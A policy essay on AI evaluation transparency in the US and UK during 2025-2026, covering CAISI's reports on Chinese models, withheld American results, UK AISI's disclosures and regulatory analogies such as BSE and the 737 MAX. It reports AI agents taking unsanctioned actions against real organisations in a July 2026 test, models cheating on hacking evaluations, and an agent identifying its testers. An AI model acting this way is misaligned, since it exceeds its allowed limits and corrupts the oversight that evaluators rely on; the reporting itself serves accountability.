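| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Less capable, more expensive and less secure than American models | Fast-growing popularity, which CAISI treated as a risk |
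| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | Cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Helped with hacking; blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Well behind the best American models at hacking; its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2 |

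### Did the reports serve to discredit rivals?

The first DeepSeek report was used to promote American AI. In the announcement, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and promoting American technology was part of the centre's job.

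But a government that only wanted to discredit Chinese companies would probably have left out some of the later findings. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was often cheaper than its American rival. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was only about four to six months behind American models, with overall abilities similar to those of one from the previous December and hacking abilities similar to those of one from February. GLM-5.2 may also have been harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, although CAISI noted that people who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards. And UK AISI, which had no mandate to promote American companies, put its name to the Kimi K3 results.

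The choice of which models to report on is more misleading than anything in the individual reports. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the two institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. They noted that the public versions had these safeguards switched on, but didn't report how well the safeguards worked or name the best-performing American models in the text. Readers could learn that a Chinese model's safeguards had failed to prevent attempted attacks, and that some American models were much better at attacking, but not whether the American safeguards would have prevented such attacks.

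The 8% figure in the DeepSeek report doesn't fill this gap. It came from a common jailbreaking technique, and determined attackers try many.

There are innocent reasons for treating the two groups differently. CAISI doesn't need a Chinese company's permission to test a model whose weights are public, so it has no confidentiality agreement to break. It also can't count on the company to fix a problem, and nobody can recall weights already downloaded, so warning users may be the most useful thing it can do. With an American company, it can report a flaw privately and wait for a repair. Even so, a reader of CAISI's published reports would learn far more about the dangers of Chinese models than about those of the American models most Americans use.

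### Restricting models without publishing the evidence

On 12 June, three days after the report of the halt, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. It used its power to control exports of sensitive technology. Anthropic had released Fable 5 that week. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called the action unprecedented. Fortune (2026) wrote that officials effectively took both models off the market, then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before making them available again.

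The public knows little about the reason for the June decision. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reported in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that another company had apparently warned the department that foreign adversaries could get round the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The classified tests that Trump had ordered ten days earlier could not have been ready. The Brennan Center also described a possible political motive. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies denied that the dispute had anything to do with the decision.

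Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, which relies on an unnamed source, described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said officials acted because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that he didn't want this to become the usual arrangement and hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

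These interventions weaken the critics' claim that a bad result need not stop a release, because the government showed it could stop one even without a licensing system. This could make a release more reassuring, since a government that holds back dangerous models leaves fewer of them in use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 90% confident that a model is safe, and believes the government holds back half of all unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. Safe models are then 1.9 times as likely as unsafe ones to get through (95% versus 50%), so her confidence should rise to about 94.5% when the model gets through. But if officials hold models back for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a quarrel with the company, her confidence should stay at 90%. Officials published no evidence that would help her judge which description better fits the June decisions.

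### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was due at the beginning of August. On 4 August officials described it to a small group of companies at the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and said they didn't plan to publish it. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), which cites people familiar with the meeting, the officials also said they would hold a public event that month to promote it. Such an event would have advertised the government's reviews without giving the public any way to judge them.

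Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that it covers "state-of-the-art" models that present risks to national security, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Models with public weights appear to be exempt. A group of officials from across the administration would carry out the reviews, with no single agency in charge. During a review, the model would stay in a secure environment, and even the company's staff would have limited access to it.

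Companies should reportedly submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. Officials would then test a model close to the public version, but the company would have little time to fix serious problems. The Brennan Center asked what would happen if officials and a developer still disagreed after 30 days. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of legal or financial retaliation.

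### The case for secrecy

The White House didn't answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, so the case for keeping it private has to rest on the order, press reports and what the tests involve. That case is stronger than it would have been in 2024. In US AISI's test, o1 solved fewer than half of a set of public hacking challenges. By July 2026, the best models could take control of the target in about half of a set of tasks based on real flaws in browser software. A report comparing several such models could help criminals choose which one to jailbreak and help foreign spies choose which one to steal.

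The best tests may also be impossible to publish. The NSA knows about foreign hackers' methods and weaknesses in American systems that others may not have discovered. Testers who use this knowledge can look for dangers that a public benchmark would miss, but publishing the tasks would reveal it. If the NSA published the exact score at which a model becomes "covered", a developer could train a model to score just below it.

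Results on unreleased models are especially sensitive because they could show foreign governments what American companies are about to achieve. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Giving the government early access to models also creates a risk that spies might steal a model from the government instead of from its developer. The Next Web noted that several federal officials had publicly questioned early access for this reason.

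These are much better reasons for hiding test tasks and results than for hiding the framework. Officials could have put the technical thresholds in a classified annex and published the rest, since knowing who conducts a review, who makes the final decision and how a company can challenge it wouldn't help anyone hack a computer.

The Kimi K3 assessment also shows that the centre can summarise a model's hacking ability without providing instructions. It is an imperfect precedent, because Moonshot was about to release the weights, so attackers could soon have run the tests themselves. Attackers would learn more from a similar summary for an American model, but the centre could delay publishing it until the company had released the model and repaired the worst flaws.

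The Journal's sources said the halt was meant to last only while officials put the order into effect. In early December, six months after Trump signed the order, NIST's list still had no new report on an American model.

### The objections

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted much of the security case. In a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June, Budd (2026) called the NSA's expertise critical and warned that adversaries might steal American technology. He still asked them to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued that published findings helped other researchers and that CAISI's reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

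Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, was more critical in a 13 August letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). He asked why CAISI had lost two directors, removed the page about its testing agreements and stopped publishing assessments. He also complained that its latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although CAISI was supposed to study both under the AI Action Plan.

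Both men were concerned about competition with China, and neither specifically asked for the results on American models. Congress could therefore get the reports it wanted without the public learning much more about the products of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

People with differing views on regulation objected to the unpublished framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune that the decision was "baffling" and wrote that the country couldn't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to regulate frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public. Merve Hickok had already objected to the order itself in *Transparency and Accountability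 Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), though Hickok wrote that few people would oppose its cybersecurity measures taken separately.

Nolan reported that smaller developers of open-weight models feared customers would switch to closed models that seemed to have government approval. Some didn't know whether they could submit a model. Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the August meeting might not volunteer for reviews because they knew too little about them. If these fears are justified, a review can give a company an advantage over its competitors even when customers know nothing about how officials conducted it.

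On 9 September a group of policy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they praised the administration's efforts to develop AI safely but said the rules for reviewing frontier models "must be public". ARI had argued in August that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not work, because it was meant to stop those companies from endangering the public.

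### The centre's independence

People might accept secret results if they were confident that the testers would speak up about a serious danger. The departures of two CAISI directors in 2026 gave them less reason for that confidence. In April the administration removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer, Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. In his letter, Khanna describes Fall's departure both as a resignation and, citing press reports, as a removal by the White House. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took charge temporarily.

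In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who wanted to protect current staff, reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others told the news agency that a closer relationship with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since officials with better access to the president may find it harder to embarrass him.

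The department that houses the centre also became less protected from political interference. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, complained on 14 October that the Commerce Department had removed an explicit ban on such interference from its scientific integrity policy in August. Wyden (2026) was mainly concerned with the census and economic statistics and didn't mention AI or the centre. But he named NIST, the centre's parent agency, among the bodies whose work the public needs to be able to trust.

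There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. But outsiders would struggle to detect such a change in a report they couldn't read, and the department had just dropped a rule that might have discouraged tampering.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with the administration on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes four layers of oversight, including internal and independent audits, and says the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

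Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the White House that the industry needed to build public confidence that its technology works as intended. No published survey appears to have measured whether the halt to CAISI's reports damaged that confidence, or whether the June restrictions improved it. In Verasight's June poll, a week after the government acted against Anthropic, most people said they knew too little about the situation to take a side. Many people may never have heard that the centre published reports. If so, the halt would have had little direct effect on their trust.

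Comparing polls from before and after June would not isolate the effect of the halt, because the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI and several accidents with AI agents happened within a few months of it. A randomised experiment like the one proposed for UK AISI could isolate that effect, and could also show whether people trust a model more or less after learning that officials once held it back.

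The Accord could give the public another source of evidence if the auditors are independent and publish their findings. Trump announced a new "Super Intelligence Force" the following week (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). But in November the Associated Press found that the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

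The task force set its first deadlines on 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before the deadline for settling what the auditors should check.

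## What does Britain's more open institute show?

In 2026, UK AISI reported on several leading American models by name, while the American centre's known reports on named models that year were all about Chinese ones. UK AISI also published a detailed account of a serious failure in its own testing. Companies kept giving it new models, although the White House reportedly obstructed this for a few weeks in the autumn. An institute can therefore publish unwelcome findings and keep its access. It is unknown whether publishing them made the British public trust AI or the institute more.

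### Reports on named models

The AI Security Institute published about 40 posts on its website between January and late October 2026. Most were about methods, general trends or partnerships. Seven dealt mainly with particular models. One of these was the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI, and the table covers the other six.

| Published in 2026 | Models | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | A significant improvement in simulated cyberattacks with many steps |
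| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The second model to complete one of these simulated attacks from start to finish |
| July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier |
| August and October (two posts) | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Took unsanctioned actions on the internet during a test |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models |

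Every finding in the table concerns hacking, so a customer can't learn from it whether GPT-5.5 would help somebody make a biological weapon.

The institute named fewer models in earlier years. Its director at the time wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that it had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models. By then its posts on particular models had covered five: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and three later versions of Claude. It published no such posts in the 11 months between the o1 report and November 2025. Because the institute had reported individually on so few of the models it tested, readers could learn very little from its silence about any one of them.

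Some of what the institute published was awkward for it. In April 2026 its staff placed an AI agent in a closed-off test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still named the institute, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Both findings give readers a reason to doubt its scores. The institute could have protected its reputation by withholding them, so publishing them is some evidence of its honesty.

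### What the Trends Report leaves out

The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 has probably reached more people than any of these posts. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, summarises the main results. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from less than 5% to more than 40% over two years.

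The announcement does not tie any of these results to a named company or model. Officials wrote that protection against misuse "still varies across companies", but did not say which companies were better. They also reported that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold, but did not name the models. Those names would help someone choosing between two chatbots.

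Safeguards failed at least once in every system the institute tested, and this is the only finding a reader can apply to a particular model. If the institute tested her chatbot before December 2025, she knows that its safeguards failed, but she can't tell how much effort it took to get past them or whether the company has since fixed the weakness.

Leaving out names is reasonable in a report meant to inform policy. A minister deciding how much to spend on cyber defence needs to know how fast models are improving, and doesn't need a ranking of companies. But without names, companies get no credit for strong safeguards.

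The government said that the report covered controlled tests and was neither a forecast nor an assessment of current real-world risks. The results were soon out of date. According to the December announcement, the length of some hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament that the institute's estimate was five months by May, and that the newest models were improving even faster. Over a year, tasks would become about 5.3 times as long at the May rate, compared with about 2.8 times at the earlier rate.

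Officials had also announced in December that no model in the institute's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". That stopped being true seven months later. They promised to publish the report regularly, but the institute's list of posts up to late October 2026 does not include a second edition. Readers had to look for newer figures in separate posts.

### Tools that others can use

UK AISI also publishes much of the software it uses for testing. In spring 2024 it released Inspect, a free program that gives a model a series of tasks, lets it use tools and scores the results, sometimes using another model to mark the answers. The institute later added dozens of ready-made tests and programs for examining what an agent did during a task.

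Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. An outside expert can read the code, check the scoring for mistakes and run the public tests on any model she can access.

But the software is only part of a test. Outsiders can't repeat the institute's confidential tests, and they usually don't have early versions of a model or versions without safeguards. Experts can therefore use Inspect to judge whether the institute is competent, which is one reason to trust it, but they can't use it to check whether the institute reported a particular result correctly.

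### The July 2026 incident

The institute's most striking disclosure was that AI models had gone beyond the limits of one of its own tests. In late July 2026, it was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking ability, and it ran seven models on them 122 times in all. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions outside the test's limits, in ten of those runs. Some were aimed at real people and organisations.

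| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

These percentages don't show how often the models normally misbehave. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs also weren't independent, since what one agent left behind on the internet affected later runs. The five other models averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 21% of its runs would still have about a 12% chance of nine clean runs, so the other models' clean records are weak evidence that they were safer.

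The conditions were also unusual. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests, so the public could not buy the models in that form. It said it could not tell when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, or how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. The most serious attempt failed because a human reviewer refused to accept the agent's work. The institute found no harm from the agents' behaviour, but admitted that in several cases this was only because people had been vigilant.

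The institute was fairly frank about its own part in what went wrong. When models were weaker, it had accepted the risk of giving agents internet access, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without breaking the rules. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The first unsanctioned actions took place on 25 July. The institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the 28th, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

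The institute published its account a week later, on 4 August, with a technical report. It promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a search of past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. It also planned an independent review by METR. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

Some of the account was favourable to the institute, which called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and wrote that it existed to uncover precisely this kind of behaviour. The second claim is generous, because the institute had set out to measure hacking ability and learned of the behaviour from a security alert. But readers could see this for themselves because the institute also published how it found out.

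### How people responded

Technology commentators quickly noticed the irony. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) treated it as another case of what he calls "genie behavior". OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported similar incidents of their own that summer.

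Ministers were open about the institute's part in the incident. Narayan listed it alongside those at the two companies in a statement to Parliament on 7 September. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in which MPs called the institute's work "invaluable" and wanted to strengthen it. So the institute does not seem to have lost its standing with Parliament because of the disclosure.

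The same MPs wrote that several recent incidents, including agents breaking out of test environments and reaching government systems, had damaged trust in AI. People could lose trust in AI because of what the institute disclosed and still have good reason to trust the institute more for disclosing it. A single question about "trust in AI" would not measure that added trust in the institute.

The committee had found the institute less forthcoming in person. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, written on the day of Narayan's statement, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote.

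Institute staff gave evidence on 13 October, in the same session as former and current employees of AI companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Such hearings matter even for an institute that publishes a lot, because it chooses what to publish and MPs can ask about what it left out.

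### Access that others can withdraw

All of this depends on access that UK AISI can't demand. Beaumont wrote that developers kept working with it because its tests were rigorous and reproducible. They may have other reasons too. He mentions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere agreed to work with the institute as part of broader agreements with the British government, so a company that shut the institute out might put the rest of its agreement at risk.

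The American government had more influence over access to models than the institute did. At a hearing on 8 July, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Byrne said that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Byrne spoke less than a month after the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

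On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that these companies were asked because they are American.

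The request reportedly covered models that the companies had launched two days before the story appeared. Kelly lists them as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Like any customer, UK AISI could presumably still have tested the public versions, but not versions without safeguards.

The White House soon lifted the restriction. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a Telegraph story of 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access. The British government partly confirmed this the next day, when officials announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The restriction had lasted 17 days from the first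 report of it. The institute was able to test Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

The institute's openness probably did not cause its loss of access. The timing could suggest retaliation, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after the incident report had embarrassed the company. But the White House gave a different reason and applied it to OpenAI as well, and Anthropic told customers that only American organisations could have Mythos 5.1 at first. UK AISI also published its unfavourable finding about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, during the dispute, and access returned two weeks later.

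Publication still carries some risk. Between November 2024 and October 2026 the institute published at least eight posts about named American models, and no company is known to have stopped cooperating in response. But if each post had carried a 30% chance of ending a company's cooperation, there would still have been about a 6% chance that none of the eight did so. The record therefore rules out only a very large risk. The institute also chose which findings to publish and may have held back those most likely to anger a company. If so, its experience is a poor guide to what would happen if it published everything.

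Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They suggest that it should also support the growth of British companies that check AI systems, by developing Inspect into an industry standard and helping to set requirements for those companies. A national accreditation body could then certify the companies that met them. The public would have testers other than the institute to rely on, though private testers would also need access to the models.

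### The argument over legal powers

Members of both houses of Parliament have asked whether access should remain voluntary. In a House of Lords exchange in June 2026, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said that Anthropic had released the model "regardless", and wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

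The Ada Lovelace Institute made a fuller case on 13 July, two weeks before the incident. Its researchers thought UK AISI had world-class technical ability but was "disconnected from regulatory action", according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). They called for a dedicated regulator that could make companies hand over models, set conditions for their release and step in when it found harm.

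Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that UK AISI's job is to study dangerous abilities and give advice that developers are free to ignore. In Ritchie's view, people who give the common reply that the institute already provides this protection misunderstand that job.

After the July incident, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary".

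Narayan made that promise in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), which opened with the story of Britain's first factory inspectors. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate to enforce them. He used the story to argue that laws need expert institutions behind them. UK AISI has the opposite problem, since it has over a hundred experts but no law to enforce.

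The government does not appear to have introduced any bill giving UK AISI a right to test models. In its report of 18 November, the Commons committee still listed the lack of such a right among ten gaps in British law, along with the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and of any power to stop a release. The closest bill is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as hospitals and utilities. On 12 October the government said it would explore using the bill and related rules to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, which might one day oblige companies to report the sort of incident that UK AISI reported voluntarily.

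A right of access would help most when a company refuses to cooperate. It would help less in a dispute like September's, because an American company could hardly ignore its own government. The committee noted that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach. Britain could require testing before a model is sold there, but a company might then launch elsewhere first.

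A regulator with every power the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed could test a model and still keep its findings secret, as American officials did when they restricted models in June. Parliament would have to require publication separately.

### Whether publishing raised trust

No published survey appears to have asked British people whether they trust UK AISI more because of what it publishes, or even whether they have heard of it. Approval from MPs and attention from well-known technologists are poor substitutes, because both groups follow AI far more closely than most voters do.

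Comparing Britain with the United States would not settle the question, because the two institutes and their governments differ in too many other ways. Comparing British polls from before and after 4 August would not settle it either, because people were also hearing about the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer.

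## How have other safety regulators earned or lost public trust?

UK AISI is three years old, so nobody knows yet whether its openness will earn lasting trust. Regulators of food, aircraft, cars and medicines have much longer records. The British government lost public trust by playing down the danger of mad cow disease, and American aviation officials lost the confidence of foreign regulators after two crashes of a plane they had certified. Car crash testers and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have generally done better, partly because outsiders can check much of their evidence.

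### British beef and the Food Standards Agency

In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. A government working party led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood reported in 1989 that people were unlikely to catch it, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the conclusion far more often than the warning. In May 1990 the chief medical officer said everyone could eat British beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

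On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people as a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. By February 2025 the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) had recorded 178 British deaths from confirmed or probable cases of the variant.

The BSE Inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, found in *Volume 1 Findings and Conclusions* (2000) that the government had not lied about BSE or favoured farmers over consumers. Officials sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote, and they wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction. But the inquiry concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake", and that people felt betrayed when the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans.

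The reassurance also weakened the precautions. In 1989 the government banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. According to the BSE Inquiry, the government did not tell even the people enforcing such rules that BSE might endanger human life, and the widespread belief that BSE posed no danger to people made enforcement less rigorous. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses.

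Anyone could read Southwood's warning. *BSE in the UK*, a study of the government's communication about the risk, found that advisers and policymakers later changed their views as new information arrived, but that nobody clearly told the public.

In April 2000 the government made a new body, the Food Standards Agency (FSA), responsible for food safety. When the inquiry reported that autumn, the agency promised never again to withhold vital information about food risks, according to Just Food. Its first chairman, Krebs (2005), wrote that the board had discussed and decided all food policy in public. Usually 50 to 100 people attended, and another 1,800 watched his last meeting online. He also said the agency was honest about what scientists didn't know, such as whether BSE had infected sheep.

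It is hard to tell how much trust this openness earned. In 2002 a health minister told Parliament that 71% of consumers had heard of the agency and about 80% of those trusted it (Hansard, 2002). That is about 57% of all consumers. But the old agriculture ministry had run no similar surveys, so nobody can say how much trust had risen. Krebs cited later surveys in which trust in the agency increased, but as its departing chairman he had a reason to choose favourable evidence.

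More than two decades later, trust was at a similar level. The Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2* (2026) surveyed 5,898 adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in the summer of 2025. Of those who knew something about the agency, 79% trusted it to do its job. The agency's separate *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026) put trust at only 60% to 64% between April and June 2026. The gap of at least 15 percentage points is a good reason not to make too much of either survey.

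The Food Standards Agency made decisions in public but still lost trust at times. Trust in the agency fell between late 2022 and mid-2023, as did trust in government generally. *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System*, by researchers from the agency and the polling company Ipsos, concluded that no simple set of actions could guarantee high trust. People can also disagree with decisions they watched officials make. The Independent's *Food watchdog is 'biased against organic food', says its own review* reported that an otherwise favourable official review in 2005 found a widespread loss of confidence in the agency's independence because of its support for genetically modified food and its attacks on organic produce. The newspaper had campaigned against the agency on both subjects.

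*Precautionary bans or sacrificial lambs* (2004) examined the agency's 2002 consultation with outsiders about the risk of BSE in sheep, and found that the agency had restricted openness and left out some important groups. The study concluded that wider participation does not necessarily lead to better policy, though it may raise public confidence a little.

The Food Standards Agency still sometimes meets in private, but it says when and why. At the start of a public meeting in December 2025, the chair announced that the board would afterwards discuss a paper on food trade with the European Union in private, because negotiations were at a sensitive stage. According to the agency's published minutes, she intended to release the paper in the new year. Observers couldn't judge the paper that day, but they knew it existed and could complain if it never appeared.

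### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe to fly. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two flights. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Few pilots had heard of MCAS before the first crash, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual with the FAA's permission.

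The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Under a longstanding system, some Boeing employees checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them. Passengers could not examine that work, and the FAA did not know everything these employees knew. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". At least four of the employees checking designs for the FAA knew about this, and none told the agency.

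The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month congressional investigation, blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the report's five main themes, meaning that people who were supposed to represent the FAA worked for Boeing.

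In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, had also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. This matters because Democratic staff wrote the later report, and a reader might suspect them of being too hard on a Republican administration's FAA.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw this as evidence that the rules were flawed, because two of the compliant planes had crashed in less than five months. Compliance with a procedure is reassuring only if the procedure reliably finds dangerous faults.

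Other countries' regulators had usually accepted most of the FAA's work without repeating it. After the Ethiopian crash, China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, and European regulators did so on 12 March. The FAA said that day that its review had found no systemic problems and "no basis" for grounding the plane. It changed its position on 13 March.

The damage to the FAA's standing lasted much longer. The FAA cleared the redesigned plane in November 2020, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency did its own review and did not clear it until January 2021. The European agency also let pilots switch off a distracting false alarm, which the FAA did not allow. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the plane until January 2023.

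In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX planes. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks.

### Crash-test ratings

Crash testers publish much more of their evidence. Euro NCAP, a testing programme backed by European governments and by motoring and consumer groups, published its first ratings in February 1997. Its engineers drove each car at 64 km/h into a barrier that covered 40% of its front, and also tested side impacts. They measured the forces on dummies and used the results to give each named model a star rating. Anyone could read the protocol, and a manufacturer that disputed a result could repeat the test.

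The Rover 100, a small car designed around 1980, earned one star. Rover stopped making it within a year, though a design that old might not have lasted much longer anyway. Manufacturers complained that the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 earned four that July, five months after the first results.

A good rating has also meant better protection on the road. In *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (2010), Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared injuries in two-car collisions in Sweden. The estimated risk of a fatal injury was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, with a margin of error of 32 percentage points. Even the low end of that range, a reduction of about 36%, would matter to anyone choosing a car.

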